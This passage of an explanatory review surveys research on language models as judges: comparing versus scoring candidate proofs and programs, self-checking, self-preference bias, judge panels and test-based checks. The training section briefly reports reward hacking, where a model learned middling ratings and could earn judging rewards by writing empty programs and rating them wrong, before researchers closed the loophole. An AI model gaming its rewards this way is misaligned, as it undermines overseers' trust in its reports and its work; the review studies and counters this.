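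In a larger analysis of best-of-4 choices on 3,741 questions, comparing answers had a recovery of 51.3%, against 20.7% for scoring them. But almost none of those questions had all six pairwise comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

### Choosing a proof

Mathematical proofs can be judged by a firmer standard than chat answers because a proof is either sound or not, though an expert has to check it. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected more than 5,000 proofs by language models and asked experienced mathematics competitors to mark each one correct or incorrect. When two of them marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time.

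OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 hard competition problems, and experts marked all of them. The same model then chose one proof per problem in four ways: labelling each proof correct or incorrect, scoring each from 0 to 7, running a knockout tournament, and comparing every pair. The researchers call the last method "Swiss", although it is a full round robin, and they used a Bradley–Terry fit to turn its verdicts into a ranking.

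A single proof was correct about 26% of the time. Choosing a proof by labelling or scoring the candidates raised this to about 36%, and choosing by round robin raised it to 47%. The knockout did about three points worse than the round robin. The set had only 60 problems, so the gap of roughly ten points between comparing and scoring is about six problems. On a larger set of 134 problems, the round robin again did best, improving on a single proof by 17 points.

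Labels and scores stopped helping after about five proofs, while comparisons kept improving the result up to eight. We would expect this if the judge called several proofs correct or gave them the same high score. The choice among those proofs would then be random, and another tied proof would only add a candidate to the draw. By comparing proofs directly, the judge could still find that the new one was better than the current favourite.

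*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) came to the opposite conclusion from *The Open Proof Corpus*, published the same year. It reports that grading each proof on a seven-point scale selected better proofs than a tournament did. The test had 29 problems, each with 16 proofs written by OpenAI's o3. The best grader, which combines several gradings and uses a marking scheme for each problem, made picks nearly as good as a perfect judge's. A marking scheme gives the judge a reference point outside the proof, which is what Hsee and colleagues argued people need when they judge an option alone.

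To resolve the conflict, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, 2025) ran both methods on both sets of problems. They used two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, and repeated each test eight times. Which method did better depended on the model and the set of problems. Marking schemes and reference proofs didn't improve either method.

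Scoring on a seven-point scale was no better overall at finding correct proofs than judging each proof correct or incorrect. It did find proofs with higher grades, because it could pick the best of several wrong ones.

Each problem in the 29-problem set is worth 3.4 percentage points, so even a ten-point difference would be only about three problems, too few to settle which method is better. Only 14 of the problems had a proof that earned at least 6 out of 7, so no judge could have picked a correct proof on the other 15.

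Selecting among one model's proofs of the same problem does reduce a problem with ordinary accuracy tests, which is that superficial clues can produce a good score. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that called a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle", and otherwise called it right only if the proof contained three hyphens in a row. On 292 proofs from *The Open Proof Corpus*, this rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use hyphens to separate sections. When all the candidates come from one model and answer the same problem, the word "triangle" can't help distinguish them, and the hyphens are a much weaker clue.

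### Comparing first, then scoring

When there are many proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues recommend using a knockout to reduce them to a short list, then having the judge score each remaining proof many times. In one trial, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs of a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The knockout kept 16, and the judge scored each of those 32 times.

Each knockout comparison removes one proof, so this takes 240 comparisons and 512 scores, or 752 prompts in total. Scoring all 256 proofs 32 times would take 8,192 prompts, and comparing every pair would take 32,640. The combined method chose a correct proof in half the runs, while a baseline without the extra sampling produced none. The researchers tested only one problem, which they chose because GPT-OSS-120B could just about solve it.

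They also tried the combination on problems with a numerical answer, which a program can check. It answered every problem on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, correctly in all eight runs. On these problems it did at least as well as the knockout alone and clearly better than taking the most common answer.

Even repeated scoring isn't a reliable way to decide when to reject every candidate. GPT-5 judged 48 wrong proofs for the hardest problems from the same Olympiad and called seven of them correct. Taking the majority of five verdicts didn't fix this. A best-of-n system choosing among these proofs would have returned one of the seven as correct.

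### Rating two solutions side by side

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models choose among their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems. They found that models solved up to 10 percentage points more problems when they judged solutions in pairs than when they scored each solution once. The judge sees two solutions in one prompt and rates each from 1 to 10. The solution with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings are a tie.

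This is the mixed case described at the start. The scoring baseline used the same scale but showed only one solution. The experiment therefore tests whether seeing a competing solution helps, and provides little evidence about whether choosing is easier than rating.

Wins with a large gap in ratings count for more. For ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the weight of a comparison is

w = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ),

where τ is 0.1. Ratings of 8 and 3 give a weight of 5/9 ≈ 0.56, and ratings of 6 and 5 give 1/9 ≈ 0.11. The minimum of 0.1 therefore matters only for ties, which would otherwise have no weight.

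A solution's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie as half a win. If it beats one opponent by 8 to 3 and loses to another by 6 to 5, its score is

0.56 / (0.56 + 0.11) ≈ 0.83,

whereas an ordinary count would give it one win out of two, or 0.5. The method treats the narrow loss as weak evidence, which is sensible if the size of the gap reflects how sure the judge is. If the judge gives a confident but wrong rating, the weighting makes the mistake more costly.

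The program first pairs each solution with at least two others, starting with random pairs and then matching solutions with similar scores. It uses the remaining comparisons on solutions that are close together in the ranking, as in a Swiss tournament. With 16 solutions, Singh and colleagues allowed 16, 32 or 48 comparisons, out of 120 possible pairs.

Pairwise judging's largest gain over scoring was 10.0 points, for GPT-OSS-20B on the HMMT mathematics competition. That is about three of the 30 problems in the February 2025 round. The gains on larger sets are more convincing. On 165 programming problems from CodeContests, pairwise judging raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% to 73.3% and that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 39.4% to 46.1%. On 279 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the gains were 8.6 and 4.3 points for the two models respectively.

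The method also worked on repairs to real software. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of 300 reported bugs and then judged them without running any code. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, taking the patch that rated highest when each was scored separately fixed 28.3%, and taking the tournament winner fixed 33.3%.

Singh and colleagues attribute the weakness of separate scoring to scores that bunch at the top of the scale. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave a perfect 10 to 12 of its 16 solutions, although only four were correct, and the scoring method picked a solution that was too slow. On another problem, the model gave the only correct solution an 8 and a wrong one a 10, but the correct solution won every comparison in the tournament.

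Ties seem to have hurt scoring on the software bugs too. In one example, the ranking by score lists patches 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 in numerical order ahead of the other two. These six probably tied, and the program picked the first. Part of pairwise judging's advantage may therefore come from breaking ties that scoring left to an arbitrary rule.

Seeing the patches together could also mislead the judge. One bug in Django, a web framework, needed only a short change to one file. Separate scoring picked a patch that made this change, but the tournament picked a longer patch that changed two files and introduced new errors. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more complex patch can look more thorough next to a simple one. Jeong and colleagues found similar mistakes when judges compared misleading answers.

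Comparing answers in pairs mattered more than how the pairs were chosen. Selecting answers with the tournament gave correct solutions to 76.3% of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, and using the same number of random pairings gave 72.5%, a difference of five problems.

### Counting the prompts

The judging methods in these experiments often had very different budgets. The table shows how many judging prompts each used per problem:

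| Experiment | Scoring | Comparing | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg, 4 answers | 4 | 6 | Scoring |
| Dekoninck and colleagues, 8 proofs, knockout | 8 | 7 | Comparing |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, 8 proofs | 256 | 28 | Neither |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, 16 proofs | 512 | 120 | Neither |
| Singh and colleagues, 16 solutions | 16 | 16 to 48 | Comparing |

The knockout in Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a fair comparison with scoring. The judge had to read 14 proofs instead of eight, but the knockout used one fewer prompt than scoring and led to clearly better choices.

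Mahdavi and colleagues used far more prompts to score proofs than to compare them in a tournament. They scored each proof 32 times because selection kept improving up to about that number. To match the tournament, scoring needed nine times as many prompts on problems with eight proofs and more than four times as many on those with 16. With the same number of prompts for each method, the tournament would probably have done better.

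Singh and colleagues also tested the two methods with the same total number of prompts, counting those used for both writing and judging solutions. With 64 prompts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct could write 16 solutions and make 48 comparisons in a tournament, or write 32 solutions and score each once. The tournament solved about 45% of the programming problems, and scoring solved about 33%.

This comparison still puts scoring at a disadvantage, because the extra prompts were used to score more solutions instead of scoring each one more times. If many wrong solutions get a 10, adding 16 more solutions mostly adds more wrong ones to the tie. A better test would score each of the 16 solutions three times, which also takes 48 judging prompts. Repeated scoring helped in Zhang and colleagues' search experiments, so it might have closed some of the gap here.

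### Finer scores

Another way to deal with ties is to get more information out of each score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* on agents' complete attempts at terminal tasks. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of pairs.

Rounding a score to a whole number can easily erase a judge's mild preference, as one pair illustrates. The task was to make a slow database query faster without changing its result. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that the new one returned the same data. The other never made this check on the real database. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the difference but described it in mild terms, such as "slightly cleaner".

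Kwok and colleagues use a scale of 20 levels and average over the judge's probabilities, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. They label the levels with letters so that each score is a single token with its own probability. They also repeat the judgement and use several criteria. The score of an attempt is

R = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g),

where *C* is the number of criteria, *K* is the number of repetitions, p(v_g) is the probability of the letter v_g in that judgement, and φ(v_g) is the number the letter stands for.

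Each change made the judge more accurate at telling successful attempts from failed ones. Using the probabilities of 20 letters instead of only the most probable letter raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating the judgement 16 times raised it from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, while the individual criteria gave between 75.2% and 76.4%. Reading the probabilities is the most efficient of the three changes because it needs no extra prompts, but some developers don't let users see them.

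Kwok and colleagues attribute the first gain to a higher signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average gap between the scores of successful and failed attempts divided by the standard deviation of that gap. But this ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, accuracy would rise by less than one point, from Φ(0.775) ≈ 78.1% to Φ(0.799) ≈ 78.8%. Most of the 4.4-point gain therefore probably came from breaking ties.

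The paper presents this as better scoring, but its judge sees two attempts together and scores each one, as in *V1*. The result is therefore not evidence that finer scores would let a judge do as well when it sees only one attempt at a time.

The program scales *R* to lie between 0 and 1 and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the two scores into shares of a win. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, the first attempt gets 0.62 of a win and the second gets 0.38. Even with scores of 1 and 0, the shares are only 0.73 and 0.27. Over this range the formula is almost a straight line, so adding up the shares is nearly the same as adding up the gaps between scores, which makes the tournament more like averaging scores than counting votes.

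To save prompts, Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first place and once in second, so an advantage for either position tends to cancel out. The *k* attempts with the best results become "pivots", and the program compares every attempt with each pivot. For *N* attempts, the total is

N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2

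comparisons. With 20 attempts and three pivots, this is 74 comparisons instead of the 190 in a full round robin. In tests with 20 attempts per task, Kwok and colleagues report better results than with the method from *V1*, using fewer comparisons.

Even with better judging, their system sometimes failed to pick a successful attempt. It solved 86.5% of the terminal tasks. A perfect judge choosing from all the attempts that different agents had submitted to the public leaderboard would have reached 98.9%, though their system had a smaller pool to choose from.

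### Training one model to solve and judge

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge pairs of them at the same time. For each problem, the model wrote four solutions and made four judgements. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. Each judgement rated two solutions, and the training program converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

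If a solution's true value *y* is 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and its rating is *v*, the reward for a judgement is

½ Σ 1(|v − y| ≤ 0.2) (1 − |v − y|),

where the sum covers the two solutions. A rating of 0.9 for a correct solution and 0.3 for a wrong one would earn ½ × (0.9 + 0) = 0.45. The 0.3 earns nothing because it is more than 0.2 away from the truth.

The cut-off is meant to stop the model from giving every solution a middling rating, as it learned to do in early attempts, which made its judgements useless for selection. Without the cut-off, a rating of 0.5 would always earn half the maximum reward, the same on average as a confident guess that was right half the time.

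The model could also earn judging rewards by writing empty programs and then correctly rating them as wrong. Singh and colleagues stopped this by using only pairs with at least one correct solution.

Two models had the same training, except that one learned to compare pairs of solutions and the other learned to rate one solution at a time. Each model wrote 16 solutions per problem and chose one. The model trained on pairs solved 53.9% of one LiveCodeBench set, against 47.4% for the other, and was about seven points ahead on two other sets. It also used more judging prompts, which may explain part of the difference. On that LiveCodeBench set, it made at least 32 comparisons per problem, while the other model gave 16 scores.

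Training on pairs improved the solutions themselves, which the extra prompts can't explain. With a single attempt and no selection, the model trained on pairs solved 8.7 percentage points more of CodeContests than a model trained only to write solutions, and nearly three points more of each LiveCodeBench set. On CodeContests, it also beat the model trained on single solutions by about six points. The model that only wrote solutions had eight attempts per problem during training instead of four, so using half the budget to judge pairs helped more than using it for extra attempts.

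The model did worse on all three sets of problems when it practised judging solutions it had written before training began, instead of those it was currently writing. Its mistakes presumably changed as it improved, so the old solutions no longer gave it practice at finding the new mistakes.

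## Tests of a model as judge of its own work

In several of the selection experiments, one model both wrote and judged the answers. This requires only one model, but the judge may lack the knowledge that would have prevented a mistake, and it may favour text that resembles its own. More votes from the same model won't help if they all share the problem, so a developer may need a second model or a check that doesn't use a model.

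### Why checking could be easier than solving

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that checking a solution is easier than finding one, because a model only has to test the steps already there rather than find a whole chain of valid steps from the question to the answer. Similarly, solving a Sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. A model that rarely finds a correct chain could therefore still recognise one.

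The argument fails when there are no steps to test. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer "Sydney" and then approve that answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, point out that checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a partial exception from experiments with invented facts. Models could be better at checking a fact than at producing it, but only within a certain range of exposure to it in training.

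In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubt the argument that checking an answer is easier for a language model than producing one, even for puzzles. A program that follows the rules can easily check a Sudoku. But if a language model works more by retrieving patterns that resemble its training data, the number of steps a program would need is a poor guide to what the model will find hard.

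### Early tests of self-checking

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again with the review in the prompt. The models could do this twice. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

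| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5 answered more than 1,200 questions from each set, but the other models answered only 200, so GPT-4's first drop in accuracy on GSM8K amounts to eight questions. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one than corrected a wrong one.

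Earlier papers had reported that self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to a procedure that used the known solutions and stopped as soon as the model's answer was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But each question has only five options. If a program had replaced every wrong answer with another option at random, up to twice, it would have reached

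75.8 + 24.2 × ½ ≈ 87.9%.

Nearly all of the gain could therefore have come from extra guesses. Other gains came from a weak first prompt. In the original paper's writing task with required words, some of the instructions were only in the review prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved them into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single attempt, and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1.

In these tests, the model reviewed one answer and had to decide whether to keep it, which is an absolute judgement. The prompt asked for problems, which may have pushed the model to find some. The results don't show that the same models would have failed to choose the best of several answers.

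Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles that a program can check without error. Graph colouring means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld asks for a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given way, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 wrote a solution, judged it in a separate prompt, and tried again if it had rejected the solution, up to 15 times. In another run, a program did the checking and told GPT-4 only that the answer was wrong. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of 100 problems solved, and the last two show GPT-4's errors as a judge:

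| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution and then wrote worse ones. Its overall accuracy as a judge of colourings was 72.4%, lower than the 76.4% that a program would have scored by rejecting everything, because 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong.

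Even the better figures for Game of 24 allow many mistakes, because so few of GPT-4's attempts were right. If 5% of attempts are correct, and the judge accepts 79% of correct ones and 10.4% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

(0.05 × 0.79) / (0.05 × 0.79 + 0.95 × 0.104) ≈ 29%.

The system did much worse, at 3%. GPT-4 may have judged its own new attempts less accurately than the solutions in the separate test of its judging, or its criticism may have misled it in later attempts.

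Tree of Thoughts had solved 74% of the same 100 puzzles, also with GPT-4 in both roles, but its judge had the easier task of putting the candidates for each step in roughly the right order. In Stechly and colleagues' system, each verdict decided whether to stop, which required an absolute judgement rather than a ranking.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, ran a test closer to the vote in Tree of Thoughts. Each of 14 models wrote several answers to a question and then picked the best from a list. Across four tasks, the model's choice was not reliably better than a random pick from the same list in 54 of 56 tests. Both exceptions were on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, where Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 53.2% with a random pick to 56.4% with its own choice. On the same questions, the smallest Llama 2 fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. The models also scored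 each answer separately, which made little difference.

Most of the differences were close to zero or negative, so these models were at best weak judges of their own answers. However, a gain that isn't statistically reliable may still be real, and choosing among answers can help only on questions where some are right and others wrong.

### Self-checking by reasoning models

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. The judge read one solution at a time, reasoned about it, and called it correct or incorrect. The researchers measured the benefit of a judge as

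gain = precision − generator's accuracy,

where precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. This is how much accuracy would rise if the generator kept trying until the judge accepted a solution. For example, if half the generator's solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% and the gain is 25 points.

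Models gained least from checking their own solutions. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something, but the stronger reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, gained almost nothing. Reasoning training made Qwen models better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

This doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning models are worse judges. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families. A model that checks its work while solving a problem has already removed the errors it can find, and it tends to miss the remaining ones again when prompted to check its solution. A more accurate generator also leaves less room for improvement. If 95% of solutions are correct, even a perfect judge can raise accuracy by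 only five percentage points.

Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about facts or specialised knowledge, as expected from the argument about checking.

Selection tests on harder problems show more clearly what reasoning models can do. In the experiments described earlier, o4-mini chose well among its own proofs by comparing them, and the models in *V1* chose well among their own programs. In both cases, the candidates often included a good solution but also enough wrong ones for the choice to matter. The judge also saw rival solutions, which can reveal a mistake it would miss if it saw only one.

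The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes reasoning models that produce good solutions but often can't reliably tell whether those solutions are correct when no known answer is available. Training models to judge their own solutions seems to help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that after such training, even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately, and other models' solutions as well.

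### Whether models favour their own outputs

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs higher than equally good outputs by others. A judge that only fails to find its own errors will also overrate its work, but without favouring it over others' work. There are two main explanations for self-preference. The first is that judges recognise their own outputs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied news summaries and found that judges that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. The second, proposed by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), is that judges favour text to which they assign a high probability, and a model usually assigns a high probability to its own outputs.

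Not every model favours its own answers. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged their own and one another's answers to 500 prompts. GPT-4o's answers won 42% of comparisons on average across the judges, but only 26% when GPT-4o was the judge. GLM-4-Flash's answers won 18% on average, but 34% when GLM-4-Flash was the judge. These differences show disagreement with the other judges, which may themselves be wrong.

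*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much self-preference is deserved, using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90. They also chose their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were correct. On a set of 500 maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two was right, its own was right 97% of the time.

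On the same set, Qwen2.5-72B still preferred its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other was right. This is compatible with the earlier figure because such cases were rare. Together, the two figures imply that Qwen's answer was the wrong one in only about 4% of the pairs with exactly one right answer.

The 86% looks like strong favouritism, but it has another possible cause. Suppose the judge solves the problem again before comparing the answers and repeats its original mistake. It will then prefer any answer that contains this mistake, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge chooses its own losing answer more often than the substitute, the difference is self-preference:

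self-preference = P(picks own losing answer) − P(picks another model's losing answer).

The table shows some of their results on AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, where the majority of three other models decided which answer was worse:

| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Difference from the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
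| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model was probably guessing. It picked its own worse answer half the time, which earlier methods would have counted as strong self-preference, but it picked the substitute just as often. Larger Qwen models picked their own worse answers less often, but authorship explained a larger share of those errors, about half for the 32B model and an eighth for the 7B model.

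Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, and only about half of the effects remained statistically significant. The control is imperfect because two losing answers may not be equally bad. If the judge's own losing answers tend to be slightly better than the substitutes, their quality accounts for some of the remaining difference.

### Self-preference when comparing and when scoring

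Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges that use rubrics, which are lists of requirements, each of which an output either meets or fails. The requirements are formatting rules such as "no commas" for IFEval and software tests for LiveCodeBench. A program determines the correct verdict for each requirement. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed a failed requirement, and divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

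On IFEval, the ratios for 12 judges ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and few were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20. Its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so it probably passed very few of other models' failing programs, and with such a small denominator, the ratio can be large even if GPT-5 made few errors. GPT-5's own programs may also fail in subtler ways than other models' programs. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often the judges as a whole misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups, so difficulty explains only part of its high ratio.

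On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was clearly worse when judges compared two outputs than when they scored one output or checked it against a rubric. The researchers suggest that a judge recognises its own output more easily when it sees another output beside it. This part of the study covered only open models and one kind of task, so it is limited evidence that comparing outputs increases self-preference in general.

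Ties may explain some of the difference. When judges checked one requirement at a time, 88% to 98% of the errors in a model's favour turned a loss into a tie rather than a win. In a comparison, a small preference is more likely to decide the winner, as it did with the assertive answers in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments.

Pombal and colleagues found more support for recognition than for familiarity. Among judges' own outputs on LiveCodeBench, the average ratio was 1.88 for those they identified as their own and 0.72 for the rest. Familiarity couldn't explain the whole bias, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the most familiar quarter of outputs, where the judge's own text and other models' text were about equally predictable. However, recognition may not cause the bias. A judge may guess that a program is its own because the program looks correct, and miss the error for the same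 reason.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning reduces the bias. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less after writing long chains of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this when they applied their control. In Pombal and colleagues' test on IFEval, giving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more reasoning did not reduce the models' ratios.

The bias can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective requirements, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after a correction for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored itself nearly 11 points higher.

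### When one model wrote every candidate

In Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 wrote all five plans that it judged. If it favoured its own writing, it would raise every plan's score by the same amount, so the same plan would still score highest. This bias would matter if plans had to score above a threshold, because a poor plan might then pass, or if some plans came from people or other models.

Familiarity doesn't cancel in the same way, since some of a model's outputs are more typical of it than others. If four plans are versions of Plan 1 and one is Plan 4, a judge that favours familiar text will tend to pick a version of Plan 1. Familiarity can be a poor guide to quality. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) had two models write eight programs for each of 150 problems, then picked the program to which the generator had assigned the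 highest length-adjusted probability. The selected programs passed 46.3% and 37.6% of the hidden tests for the two models, compared with 48.1% and 38.0% for the first program each model wrote. But on questions that models answered from documents, selecting by probability was the best method for two of four generators.

Shared mistakes also remain a problem. If three of five solutions misread a problem in the same way, a judge from the same model may misread it too and reject the two correct solutions. This may be why the models in Jiang and colleagues' experiments chose so poorly. A general preference for their own work can't explain the poor choices, because each model was choosing only among its own answers.

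### Panels and shared errors

Extra votes from one judge don't remove the errors that the votes share, and neither does debate between copies of a model. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K. After two rounds and nine responses in total, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% when they took the most common of nine independent answers.

A different model may make different mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that judges gained more on average from checking solutions from other model families than from checking their own. They also found that the more similar the text of two models' solutions to the same problems was, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong solutions.

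The averages probably exaggerate the advantage of an outside judge. A strong model checking its own solutions gains by catching a few difficult errors, while its gain from checking other families' solutions includes those of much weaker models, whose errors are more frequent and more obvious. A developer choosing a judge for a particular generator should compare candidate judges on that generator's solutions.

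Judges from different model families still share errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at requirements that every generator had failed, so the correct verdict was always "failed". Any agreement beyond chance must therefore come from judges wrongly passing the same items. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among five judges from different families was 0.15 on 1,850 such items from LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on IFEval, though IFEval had only 60 items.

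Shared errors limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If instead all three are wrong on the same 10% of items and make their other errors independently, the majority is right 87% of the time, and adding more judges like them cannot raise that above 90%.

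Panels helped in Pombal and colleagues' experiments. On LiveCodeBench, the majority vote of five judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4. A majority needs at least three votes and only one judge was GPT-5, so at least two judges from other families must have passed each incorrect program that the panel passed. Part of GPT-5's original ratio therefore probably reflects errors that are hard for any judge to see, rather than a preference for its own work.

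To weight the judges on a panel, Qian and colleagues add a number σₖ for each judge *k* to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(judge k prefers 1 to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b) / σₖ)).

For a quality gap of 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the better output 88% of the time, while a judge with σ = 2 does so only 62% of the time. The method estimates each judge's σ from the judges' comparisons alone and gives more weight to judges with a smaller σ.

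Zhang and colleagues instead trained a small network to adjust each judge's verdicts towards the consensus, using features such as how closely an answer resembles the judge's own. This raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They expect the method to make the best judges slightly less accurate and warn that it may strengthen any bias most of the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

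### Checks from outside the model

A program that tests the output doesn't share the model's misconceptions. In Ramesh and Huang's experiment with 150 programming problems, picking the program that passed the most public tests worked far better than relying on the generator's confidence. The figures show the percentage of hidden tests that the selected program passed:

| How the system picks a program | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Codestral-22B |
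|---|---|---|
| Takes the first one | 48.1 | 38.0 |
| Generator's confidence | 46.3 | 37.6 |
| Public tests, code structure and a judge's rating | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Public tests alone | 67.6 | 60.1 |

Adding a model judge's rating and two measures of code structure to the test results made the choice slightly worse. The comparison favours testing, because the public tests resemble the hidden ones. When a task comes without tests and a model has to write them, the tests may reflect the model's misunderstanding of the task.

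Test results can also go to the judge or back to the generator. Chen, White and colleagues' judges became much more accurate when they could see what each program did. Ramesh and Huang gave Qwen3-Coder a list of the checks its program had failed and let it write one revision, which replaced the original only if it scored higher. On 25 tasks, the combined score for correctness and security rose from 75% to 85%. The models in Huang and colleagues' study did not have this safeguard and often replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

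Stechly and colleagues' checking programs helped even when GPT-4 received no feedback from them. The system gave GPT-4 the same prompt up to 25 times and returned the first solution that the program accepted. This solved 42% of the Game of 24 puzzles and 44% of the graph colourings, more than any version with feedback and 15 attempts. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when it was told which step had failed, compared with 72% in 25 attempts without feedback. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 produced so few correct solutions that 25 attempts solved only 14% of the problems.

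When a reference answer exists, it is a simpler outside check. If the answer is a number, a program can compare it directly, but then the system already has the answer the model is supposed to find. For proofs, a reference can guide a judge without settling the verdict, and the experiments described earlier had mixed results on whether it helps. Precise criteria don't guarantee a fair judge either. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 on software tests, a bias that running the tests would have eliminated.

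Outside checks cover only what a program can test. Ramesh and Huang point out that a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, can confirm that code is well formed but not that it solves the problem. A program could check the length of the five essay plans or whether they mention disabled residents, but it couldn't determine which plan would lead to the most persuasive essay.

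## What training runs and deployed systems show

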